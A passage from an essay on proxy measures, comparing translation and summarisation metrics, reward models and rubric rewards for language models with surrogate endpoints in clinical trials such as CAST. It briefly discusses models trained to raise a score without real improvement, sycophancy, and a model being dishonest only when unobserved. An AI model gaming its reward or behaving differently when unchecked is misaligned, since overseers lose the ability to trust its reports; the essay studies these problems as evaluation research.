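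Outliers can hide agreement between a metric and human raters as well as exaggerate it. In a 2005 evaluation of seven Arabic-to-English entries, the one that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in raters' scores for how well the seven entries preserved meaning, but 87% when this entry was excluded. The other six were all the same kind of statistical system, trained on the same texts. BLEU also greatly underestimated Systran, a program based on hand-written rules. BLEU therefore worked best for comparing systems that made similar kinds of mistakes.

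Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human judgements from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, its original purpose, but not for evaluating other kinds of text, scoring individual texts or testing scientific hypotheses. The limit on individual texts matters for training because reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer.

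### Training on the metric

Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU suitable for tuning a system until a better metric was available. In 2006, tuning meant setting the relative weights of a system's components. Neural networks have millions of adjustable weights, so training has many more ways to raise the score without improving the translation.

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained a model to imitate reference translations and then used reinforcement learning with a reward closely related to BLEU. For English to French, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings did not improve. On a scale from 0 to 6, they were 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. The raters saw only 500 sentences, so they could have missed a small improvement.

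In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found a clearer conflict between ROUGE scores and human judgement. They trained three versions of a model that summarises news articles, one by imitation, one by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, and one by a mixture of the two. Five people then rated 100 summaries from each version on a scale from 1 to 10.

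| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE-1 score was the hardest to read, partly because its summaries often ended in short, broken-off sentences. ROUGE does not measure whether a sentence is complete. But the version trained on both ROUGE and imitation did better than the one trained on imitation alone in all three columns, so training on ROUGE helped somewhat as long as imitation kept the sentences intact.

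### When the metric is a neural network

Many newer metrics are neural networks trained on people's ratings. COMET, for example, predicts the rating a person would give a translation, using the source text and a reference translation. It does much the same job as a reward model in RLHF, and developers now use metrics like it to train translation systems.

The WMT contest of 2025 shows the result. In August, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, published an automatic ranking and warned that it might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among candidate translations. The official ranking, based on human ratings, followed in November. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The human ratings, out of 100, were less favourable:

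| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine translation | Place among machine translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2nd |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2nd |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5th |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4th |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7th |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | joint 12th |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it by reinforcement learning, using a learned metric called XCOMET and a language-model judge as the reward. The automatic ranking combined five scores, including one from a smaller version of XCOMET and two from judges that used a method similar to the reward judge's. Kocmi and colleagues think this overlap may explain why the system ranked lower in the human evaluation than in the automatic one. They saw similar drops for other systems, some of which had also used metrics in training or to choose translations.

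The metrics overestimated the quality of Shy-hunyuan-MT, but it was still a good system. Raters judged it the best of the small models for 10 language pairs.

The Egyptian Arabic result has a different cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics that don't take the target language as an input are likely to miss this. Human raters gave each of the four systems ranked highest by the automatic metrics less than 4 out of 100, while they gave GPT-4.1 77. This failure would have distorted the ranking even if nobody had trained on the metrics.

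A controlled experiment in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of optimisation more clearly. A 7-billion-parameter translation model wrote 20 candidate translations of each text, and a metric picked the one most similar to the rest. The table gives average scores for English to Chinese, where higher is better.

| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
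|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, no choice | 87.2 | 72.9 | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Chosen by BLEURT (another learned metric) | 87.1 | 74.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

Each learned metric gave its highest score to the translations that had been selected using that same metric. A lead of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this is an overestimate when COMET was used to select the translations. Other studies have found that human raters do judge translations selected this way to be better, but it is hard to tell how much of the higher score reflects a real improvement.

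A common precaution is to optimise for one metric and evaluate with another. This offers limited protection because learned metrics are trained on similar data and tend to share the same errors. Choosing translations with BLEURT, for example, also distorted COMET's scores for individual texts. At the 2024 WMT contest, a system that used COMET to choose its translations came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. When Pombal and colleagues used various metrics to compare that system with its rivals, COMET's results matched the human raters' judgements about as well as those of two other learned metrics that the system had not used to choose translations.

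They also tried to correct COMET by using other metrics to predict the score it would have given without interference. For comparisons with the strongest systems, this raised agreement with raters only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685.

Lavie and colleagues measured how much tuning on metrics had weakened the metrics' agreement with human raters in the 2025 results by leaving out systems that might have been tuned this way. COMET's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's hardly changed (0.770 to 0.769), presumably because few developers still optimise for it. An old, crude metric can therefore regain some of its value once developers stop training on it.

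### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers of chat models face the same question when they choose a reward model. Reward-model benchmarks pair each prompt with a good answer and one or more worse ones, and measure how often the reward model scores the good answer highest. Two studies from 2025 looked at how well this agreement, measured before training, predicts the results afterwards.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model's benchmark score was a good predictor of how well it picked the best of several finished answers, but a weaker predictor of how well it worked in reinforcement learning. A high-scoring reward model could produce poor results in reinforcement learning if its developers had built it on a different base model than the one being trained.

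Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify another reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A benchmark checks only the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that always puts the best of eight answers first, but scores it 0.51 and the others 0.50, would get a perfect benchmark score. Yet the formula for advantages would give the best answer less than +0.01, so training would barely change the model. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can produce faster improvement. Dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, would restore the signal, but it would also magnify any noise in such closely spaced scores.

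The spread of a reward model's scores also depends on the model being trained. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so a single benchmark number cannot describe the spread for every model.

### The case for automatic metrics

Despite their criticisms, Callison-Burch and colleagues thought BLEU's advantages were "still very strong", because it is inexpensive and lets researchers do many tasks they could not do with human raters. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first attracted attention in 2017 with record BLEU scores on two WMT translation tasks. Researchers probably would not have tried as many designs if each one had needed weeks of human rating.

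The gains were also too large to be an artefact of the metric. By 2025, human raters found that the best system in the WMT contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat professional translations in 10 of 16 language pairs. Gemini is a general-purpose language model, so BLEU contributed to this result only indirectly.

Newer metrics can also track human judgement much better than BLEU does. In the 2019 data, after Mathur and colleagues removed the outliers, the learned metric ESIM had a correlation with human judgement of 0.90 for English to Kazakh, compared with 0.58 for BLEU. For English to German, the correlations were 0.93 for ESIM and 0.81 for BLEU.

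The 2025 results complicate this. Lavie and colleagues report two kinds of agreement with raters, one for comparing whole systems and one for comparing translations of the same passage:

| Metric | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| A model that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

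GPT-4.1 was clearly the best of these at comparing systems, but on single passages it did worse than simple counts of matching letters or words. The 2022 version of COMET did no better than BLEU at either task. Lavie and colleagues had not expected the older metrics to do so well, and suggest that harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages may be part of the reason. A metric that is good at ranking systems may therefore be a poor source of rewards for individual answers.

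Some of the disagreement between metrics and human ratings comes from differences among the raters. In the 2025 contest, the correlation between raters who scored the same translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese, so no metric could have matched each of the Chinese raters closely. Human evaluation can also favour the qualities that are easiest to mark. Literary texts received the highest scores of any type, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that raters who are asked to mark errors may give high scores to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

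### What a correlation before training can promise

A high correlation between a metric and human judgement means that, among the systems people have already rated, those the metric scored higher were usually the ones people rated higher. This is good evidence that the metric can be used to compare new systems of the same kind, if the gap between their scores is large and nobody has optimised for the metric. The correlation cannot show which features of the output will change during training.

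Suppose a metric is the sum of quality and a habit that raters do not value, such as a confident tone. Across existing systems, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the habit varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The metric's correlation with quality is therefore 0.96. A developer then trains on the metric, and the model gains 0.5 in quality and 1.0 in the habit, because tone is easier to change. The score rises by 1.5, but only a third of that increase comes from better quality. The habit barely affected the correlation because the existing systems differed little in it.

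Checking whether this has happened requires new human ratings after training, but collecting them need not take long. Paulus, Xiong and Socher collected ratings for only a hundred summaries from each version and found that the version with the highest automatic score was hard to read.

New ratings only help if they cover the behaviour in question. A reward model could agree with doctors on 95% of medical messages and still be wrong about every message like the daughter's, if those make up the other 5%. Training on it would then teach the language model to guess, and the 95% agreement would not reveal the problem.

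## Clinical trials: surrogate endpoints that misled

Researchers can check a translation metric against new human ratings within weeks, but testing whether a drug prevents deaths may require following thousands of patients for years. Medical researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something quicker to observe, such as blood pressure, tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood, and take an improvement in it as a sign that patients will live longer or feel better.

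Measuring a surrogate endpoint instead of a clinical outcome such as death can save a great deal of time and money. Suppose a drug cuts the share of patients with an abnormal heart rhythm from 60% to 20%, and the death rate from 6% to 4%. A trial needs fewer than 25 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in rhythm by the usual statistical standard, but nearly 1,900 to have the same chance of detecting the change in deaths.

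*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, a 2025 review of treatments for kidney disease, reports that surrogate endpoints are the basis for more than half of all drug approvals in the United States and Europe. Medicine therefore has a long record of what researchers find when they later measure mortality.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave it prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains why doctors worried about these beats. An extra beat comes before the heart has filled, so it pumps too little blood, and a run of them can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that kills within minutes. Heart-attack patients with frequent extra beats also died more often than those without. Both a mechanism and a correlation therefore suggested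 that reducing extra beats would reduce deaths.

Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed extra beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disturbance, according to the case report *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Doctors also gave such drugs to people whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. By the late 1980s hundreds of thousands of Americans were taking them each year, although nobody had yet shown that they saved lives.

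The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would reduce deaths from arrhythmia. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats were suppressed entered the main comparison, so treatment had already succeeded in all of them by the surrogate measure. In that comparison, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo.

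The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 1989, after patients had been in it for an average of ten months. In the final count, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) gives the margin of error for the increase as 1.6 to 4.5 times, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Most of the additional deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms (43 against 16), which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drugs had suppressed the harmless irregularities but set off fatal ones. A second trial continued with moricizine, but the investigators stopped it in 1992 because more patients were dying on that drug too.

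Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. Jeremy Howick presents it as a reason to trust trial statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman thinks this leaves out the manufacturers, whose money helped keep the theory in favour. The same difficulty arises with AI developers, since somebody often profits from a measure that is easy to use.

### How a correlated surrogate fails

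A made-up example shows how a drug can improve the surrogate while raising the death rate. Of every 100 untreated patients, 60 have frequent extra heartbeats and 8% of them die, while 3% of the other 40 die, for a total of six deaths. The drug reduces the number with frequent extra beats to 20, which alone would lower deaths to four. But it also damages the heart in another way that kills five more patients in every 100, whether or not they have extra beats, bringing the total to nine.

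| | Patients with frequent extra beats | Death rate among them | Death rate among the rest | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 60% | 8% | 3% | 6 |
| Drug, if it acted only on the beats | 20% | 8% | 3% | 4 |
| Drug, with its other effect | 20% | 13% | 8% | 9 |

The drug prevents two deaths by reducing extra heartbeats, the surrogate, but causes five in another way, so three more patients die. In a trial that counted only extra beats, the drug would appear very effective.

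Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test for when a surrogate can replace the true outcome. If a trial finds that treatment makes no difference to the surrogate, it must be safe to conclude that treatment makes no difference to the outcome either, and the reverse. For this to hold, the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. DeMets's lecture slides for the University of Washington put the condition in simple notation, with $T$ for the true outcome, $S$ for the surrogate and $Z$ for the treatment:

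$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing their treatment doesn't change our estimate of their chance of death. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so $P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$. (Prentice's own version uses the death rate at each moment, given the surrogate's whole history up to then.) The made-up drug meets the second condition but fails the first, because among patients without frequent extra beats, 3% die untreated and 8% die on the drug.

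Prentice's condition is hard to satisfy. He considers whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could stand in for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be wide enough to include almost every cancer that might kill, but narrow enough that women who meet it die at the same rate whether or not they were screened. Widening the definition makes equal death rates less likely. Checking the condition also requires data on deaths, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

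He also points out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a fair stand-in for heart disease when researchers compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but not when they judge a drug that lowers cholesterol. Similarly, a score could be a sound way to compare two sets of fine-tuning examples for a language model but a poor guide to the results of reinforcement learning.

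Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four routes to failure in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1996:

- The surrogate is a by-product of the disease and does no harm itself. Smokers often have yellow fingers, but bleaching them would not prevent lung cancer.
- The disease does harm in several ways, and the drug affects only the one that the surrogate records.
- The drug works in a way that the surrogate misses. Interferon gamma cut serious infections by about 70% in people with a rare immune disorder, yet it barely changed the laboratory measure of bacteria-killing that researchers had considered using as a surrogate. A quicker trial would have led them to abandon a good drug.
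- The drug has other effects that have nothing to do with the disease process, as in CAST.

The last of these resembles the simulated office work of Jiang and colleagues, where training also made models worse at leaving a tool alone.

*Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* distinguishes two kinds of association, and much confusion about surrogates comes from mixing them up. Patient-level association means that patients with better surrogate results tend to have better outcomes. Trial-level association means that treatments which improve the surrogate tend to improve the outcome. In the table, patients with frequent extra beats are five points more likely to die, with or without the drug, so the patient-level association holds. At the trial level, the surrogate improves by 40 points but deaths go up.

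A single trial can establish a patient-level association. Estimating a trial-level association takes several trials, each plotted as one point on a graph of effects on the surrogate against effects on the outcome. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026), a scheme for grading surrogates in bowel cancer, gives up to eight points for trial-level association and only two for patient-level association. Metric correlations in translation research compare finished systems, so they are not trial-level associations.

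### How often surrogates mislead

CAST is famous partly because it was so extreme. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) gives a broader picture. It compared 84 randomised trials that used a surrogate with 101 that used an outcome patients care about directly, all published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006. It matched the trials by disease, type of patient, journal and year.

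The trials that used surrogate endpoints found a benefit 62% of the time, compared with 37% for those that did not. In the 134 trials with a yes-or-no outcome, treatment effects were on average 47% larger when the outcome was a surrogate (margin of error 7% to 101%).

The 47% difference does not measure how much surrogates exaggerate benefits, because the two groups of trials tested different treatments, and even an effective cholesterol drug should change cholesterol more than it changes deaths. The surrogate trials were also half the size, and more of them took place at a single hospital. Single-hospital trials tend to report larger effects. When Ciani and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the gap shrank to 28% and could have been due to chance.

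They also describe complete failures as "relatively rare". One of their examples is the lung cancer drug gefitinib, which the FDA approved in 2003 because it shrank tumours. By 2005, trials had found no significant gain in survival, and the FDA stopped doctors from starting new patients on it. In 2015 it approved gefitinib again, this time for people whose tumours carry a particular mutation. Tumour shrinkage had indicated a real benefit, but only for some patients.

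*The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad et al., 2015) reviewed 36 articles that compared treatment effects on a surrogate with effects on survival across many cancer trials. Of the 65 correlations it found, 52% were low (0.7 or less), 25% were medium and 23% were high (0.85 or more). At a correlation of 0.7, the effect on the surrogate accounts for only about half of the variation in the effect on survival.

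Some of these surrogates may be better than they look, because patients whose cancer grows while they are on the older treatment often switch to the new one, which makes any difference in survival harder to see. But surrogates probably look better in published trials than in unpublished ones, and only five of the 36 articles tried to include unpublished trials. Those five analysed 352 of 684 eligible trials.

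Outside cancer, the evidence is often missing. The FDA keeps a public table of surrogates that it may accept. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Wallach and colleagues searched for meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials) on 37 of these surrogates, covering 32 chronic diseases, to see whether treatment effects on the surrogate were linked to effects on patients. They found none for 22 of the 37. Those surrogates may still be sound, but nobody has shown that they are. For the other 15 they found 54 meta-analyses, few of which reported a strong association, according to Emory University, where Wallach works.

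### When the regulator asks for proof

The FDA's accelerated approval route lets companies sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint if they then run a confirmatory trial. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up the cancer approvals made this way since 2013. According to the American Association for Cancer Research, the study included 129 approvals, 46 of them with more than five years of follow-up.

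Twenty of those 46 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial, 19 had not, and seven did not have results yet. Yet the FDA had converted 63% of the 46 to regular approval and withdrawn only 22%. It could do this because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate. Of all 48 conversions in the study, 29 were based on something other than longer survival, usually a second surrogate such as the time before the cancer grew.

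Many patients take these drugs before anyone knows whether they help. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) estimates that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, received one before the FDA had settled its status or before the end of 2020. About 17% took a drug for a use that the FDA later withdrew, and roughly 80% took one for a use that later gained regular approval. Given what Liu and colleagues found about conversions, we can't assume that everyone in the second group benefited.

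In 2025 Liu's group examined 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer, from vaccines to drugs for neurological diseases. Most of the main trials behind them also measured surrogates, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

### More research where a surrogate exists

These studies all concern proxy error. The medical evidence on task selection comes mainly from Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), who investigated in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* whether companies develop fewer drugs for diseases that require long trials.

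Companies usually patent a drug when they discover it, and a US patent lasts 20 years, so each year of trials leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. Managers may also be impatient for results. Cancer trials normally have to show that patients live longer, so they are slowest when the patients would live for many years anyway.

Budish and colleagues illustrate this with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company funded the first, which followed patients with metastatic cancer for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The National Cancer Institute, a government body, funded the second, which followed patients with early cancer for 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

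To see whether this was typical, they matched US survival records with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. They divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, then counted the trials open to each group. Each 10-percentage-point rise in a group's five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials accepted patients whose cancer had spread, about 6,000 accepted those with localised cancer, and only around 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

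This pattern alone could have explanations other than trial length. Dying patients may want new drugs more urgently, or scientists may have fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers. To test whether trial length mattered, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemia and lymphoma, blood cancers for which trials can be short even when patients survive for a long time. Doctors can tell from blood counts and bone marrow whether these cancers have gone into remission, and the FDA has long accepted remission as evidence. In the 39 drug approvals for which the researchers could find the details, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

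The pattern does not appear in blood cancers, although it should if demand or scientific difficulty were behind it. The estimates imply that a 10-point rise in survival goes with about 11% fewer trials in other cancers but about 12% more in blood cancers. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the difference is still between 59% and 78% after adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost.

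Blood cancers had more trials than other cancers only where the surrogate makes a trial much quicker. In the deadliest cancers, a trial is short whatever it measures, so a surrogate saves little time, and blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest. If blood cancers were simply easier to study or more fashionable, they should have had more trials at every level of survival. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study. However, something peculiar to the slower blood cancers, such as an unusually good drug target, could produce the same result, and the comparison includes only a modest number of them.

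Companies also responded more strongly to slow trials than public funders did. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and with a further 4.4% drop in privately funded ones. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly sponsored. Each of the six drugs or vaccines that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer either relied on a surrogate or had publicly funded main trials. The cervical cancer vaccines, for example, reached the market because they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

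Unlike CAST, the study by Budish and colleagues presents surrogates as a benefit. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more in blood cancers than in other cancers that started at the same level, which suggests that the additional trials led to better treatment. If survival in the other cancers had improved as much, their five-year survival rates would have been 13 percentage points higher on average. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that would have added about 890,000 years of life, which the researchers value at $89 billion. They call the estimate rough, with a margin of error from $7 billion to $172 billion.

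This study's relevance to AI is limited because remission is a good surrogate. The study measures what happens when research follows a sound measure, but a poor one may attract research just as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo, argues that drug developers use the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints as a guide when they design trials, however weak the evidence for a marker is. The FDA began publishing the table in 2018, and Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak (2022), in *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*, count more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group in it. The table does not determine every choice of surrogate, though. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* covers 61 regular approvals that rested only on surrogates, and 39 of them used one that the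 table lists for that disease.

The study also does not show whether surrogates created new research or moved it from other cancers. Blood cancers would have the same lead if companies had taken those trials away from breast or lung cancer. The claim about alignment training is usually that behaviours without a score get less attention than they otherwise would. Budish and colleagues' evidence supports the milder claim that such behaviours get less attention than scored ones. The spread of IFEval's constraints into training data has the same limitation as evidence.

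### Surrogates that worked

The standard example of a successful surrogate endpoint comes from HIV. The first AIDS drugs won approval because they raised the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. But CD4 counts were an imperfect guide to survival. In the Concorde trial of the early 1990s, people who started zidovudine early had higher counts for three years but did not live longer. Researchers then learned to measure viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, which is much closer to the cause of the disease. *Surrogate outcomes*, a study of Canada's national drug review, found that reviewers accepted viral load in every HIV application and never recommended against funding an HIV drug.

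The same reviewers were less consistent about HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. They never questioned it for insulin in type 1 diabetes, but they rejected it for two of three tablets for type 2 diabetes. This fits Prentice's view that a surrogate must be validated separately for each kind of treatment.

Cardiology, the field that produced CAST, has also had some of the most valuable surrogates. The Framingham Heart Study, funded for decades by the US government, followed residents of a Massachusetts town and identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Later trials confirmed that treatments that lowered them prevented disease. Almost all of the beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors and statins that followed reached the market because they lowered one or the other. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease in the United States has halved since 1968,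 and Budish and colleagues cite research that attributes much of this decline to such drugs.

No single company had much reason to pay for the Framingham study, because its competitors would have gained as much from the results. Budish and colleagues conclude that public spending on finding and checking surrogates could bring a large return. A well-tested scorer for medical advice would be similar, because one developer would pay the doctors and everyone who trained a model on the published scorer would benefit.

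### Which alignment behaviours have a hard outcome

Researchers could expose the error about extra beats because they could count deaths. For some behaviours of language models there is an equivalent, and for others there is nothing comparable:

| Behaviour | Quick score | Later outcome that could validate it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Automated tests | Whether maintainers accept the change, and whether it causes faults |
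| Stating confidence in a forecast | Past questions with known answers | What actually happens |
| Declining to diagnose from too little information | A search for "I don't know", or a judge's grade | The illnesses that doctors eventually find in similar patients |
| Disagreeing with a user who is wrong | Thumbs-up ratings, or a judge's grade | How the user's decision turns out, and what the user thinks later |
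| Refusing dangerous requests | A classifier's verdict on test prompts | Harm prevented, which developers can seldom observe |
| Behaving honestly when nobody is checking | Staged test scenarios | None that anyone can routinely record |

Software comes closest to medicine. METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions is much like a confirmatory trial.

The daughter's question about her father has a hard outcome too, since further tests will probably reveal why he is tired. But one patient's result would be a bad way to mark the reply. If he has iron deficiency, a model that guessed it would look better than one that said "I cannot tell from this". A clinic would have to follow, say, 200 patients whose first messages looked like hers. If 70 of them had iron deficiency and the rest had other conditions, a model that always named iron deficiency would be wrong 65% of the time,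 which would be good evidence for not naming a cause at that stage. Hospitals already record diagnoses, so such a study would mainly need patients' permission and a way to match the diagnoses to the messages.

The effects of flattery are harder to measure objectively than deaths, but so are the effects of many illnesses. Ciani and colleagues count an outcome as relevant to patients if it captures how patients feel, function or survive, and trials of painkillers depend on what patients report. OpenAI could have waited a month and then asked a random sample of GPT-4o's users whether its advice had served them well. People may still be grateful for flattery by then, so their answers would be weaker evidence than a count of deaths, but they would be further from the training signal than ratings given seconds after a reply.

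A trial like CAST is close to impossible for the last two rows. When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, it may have prevented an attack or only frustrated a chemistry student, and the developer will almost never learn which. If a model is dishonest only when nobody is checking, there is by definition no observed outcome to compare with the score. Developers can build better test scenarios, but the results would still be surrogate endpoints.

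Even where a hard outcome exists, somebody has to require that it be measured. The FDA can require a confirmatory trial and withdraw a drug that fails it. OpenAI decided for itself which tests could delay a GPT-4o release, and sycophancy was not among them. The record of accelerated approvals suggests that an outside authority would help only to the extent that it required developers to measure the real outcome. Otherwise, a developer could confirm one automatic score with another.

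AI developers have an advantage over drug companies. A patient can go through a trial only once, but a developer can train many copies of the same model in different ways and give them all the same questions, which makes it feasible to measure trial-level association directly. Twenty training runs with different data and rewards would give twenty pairs of results, each made up of the change in the automatic score and the change in doctors' grades. Grading the 300-question medical test proposed earlier would take doctors 50 hours per model, or 1,000 hours for all twenty. This is expensive for a university but costs much less than a drug trial.

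If a score passed the test in twenty short training runs, the result would hold only for training of a similar kind and strength, and a developer would need to test the score again before relying on it in a much longer run. The comparison with medicine may understate the risk that a surrogate misleads. Flecainide's chemistry does not change in response to a count of extra heartbeats, whereas reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to its score. Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely than a drug to find a way of improving the surrogate without improving the outcome it stands for.

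## Judges and rubrics: whether scoring more kinds of behaviour removes the bias

If developers neglect a behaviour because it is hard to score, the obvious remedy is to make scoring easier. This worked for abstention in mathematics once researchers could generate unanswerable problems in bulk, but that method suits only a few behaviours. Rubrics are meant to work for almost any request. Someone writes a list of criteria for the prompt, a language-model judge grades each reply on every criterion, and a formula combines the grades into a reward.

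### A rubric for the daughter's question

Suppose a developer writes five criteria for the question about the tired father, and the sampled replies are of two kinds. A frank reply states that the cause is uncertain, lists several possible illnesses and recommends tests. A confident reply states that he has iron deficiency, recommends a test to confirm it and lists warning signs.

| Criterion | Weight | Frank reply | Confident reply |
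|---|---|---|---|
| Says that these details do not point to a single illness | 5 | met | not met |
| Names at least three conditions that would fit | 3 | met | not met |
| Recommends tests that would narrow them down | 4 | met | met |
| Says which symptoms need same-day care | 3 | not met | met |
| Presents one illness as the established cause | −4 | not met | met |

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, combines such grades as follows, where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not:

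$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The positive weights add up to 15. The frank reply scores $(5+3+4)/15 = 0.80$ and the confident one $(4+3-4)/15 = 0.20$. If two of eight sampled replies are frank, the average is 0.35, so each frank reply gets an advantage of +0.45 and each confident one −0.15. This reverses the result from the verifier that compared the replies with "iron deficiency".

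Now suppose the developer replaces only the top criterion with "Identifies iron deficiency as the likely cause", again with a weight of 5. The frank reply drops to $7/15 = 0.47$ and the confident one rises to $8/15 = 0.53$. Training now favours the confident diagnosis, even though the rubric still penalises it for overconfidence. The margin is only 0.07, but a training algorithm that divides by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek-R1's does, would favour the confident reply as strongly as it favoured the frank one with the original margin of 0.60.

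A developer could easily make this change by accident, because rubrics often start from an answer key.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, half of them about diagnosis. GPT-4o turned each question's reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

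In a separate comparison, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

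The judge gave a single overall mark in every row, so the difference came from the information it was given. The human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a good reference answer. A developer could therefore avoid most of the work of writing criteria, but someone would still have to supply the reference answers.

The test somewhat favours rubric training, since HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both. A model that had only learned to write answers this judge scores highly would also have scored higher. But rubric training on science questions also raised GPQA scores, by up to a relative 7% over training on scores the judge gave unaided. GPQA is multiple-choice, so a judge's biases have little effect on the results.

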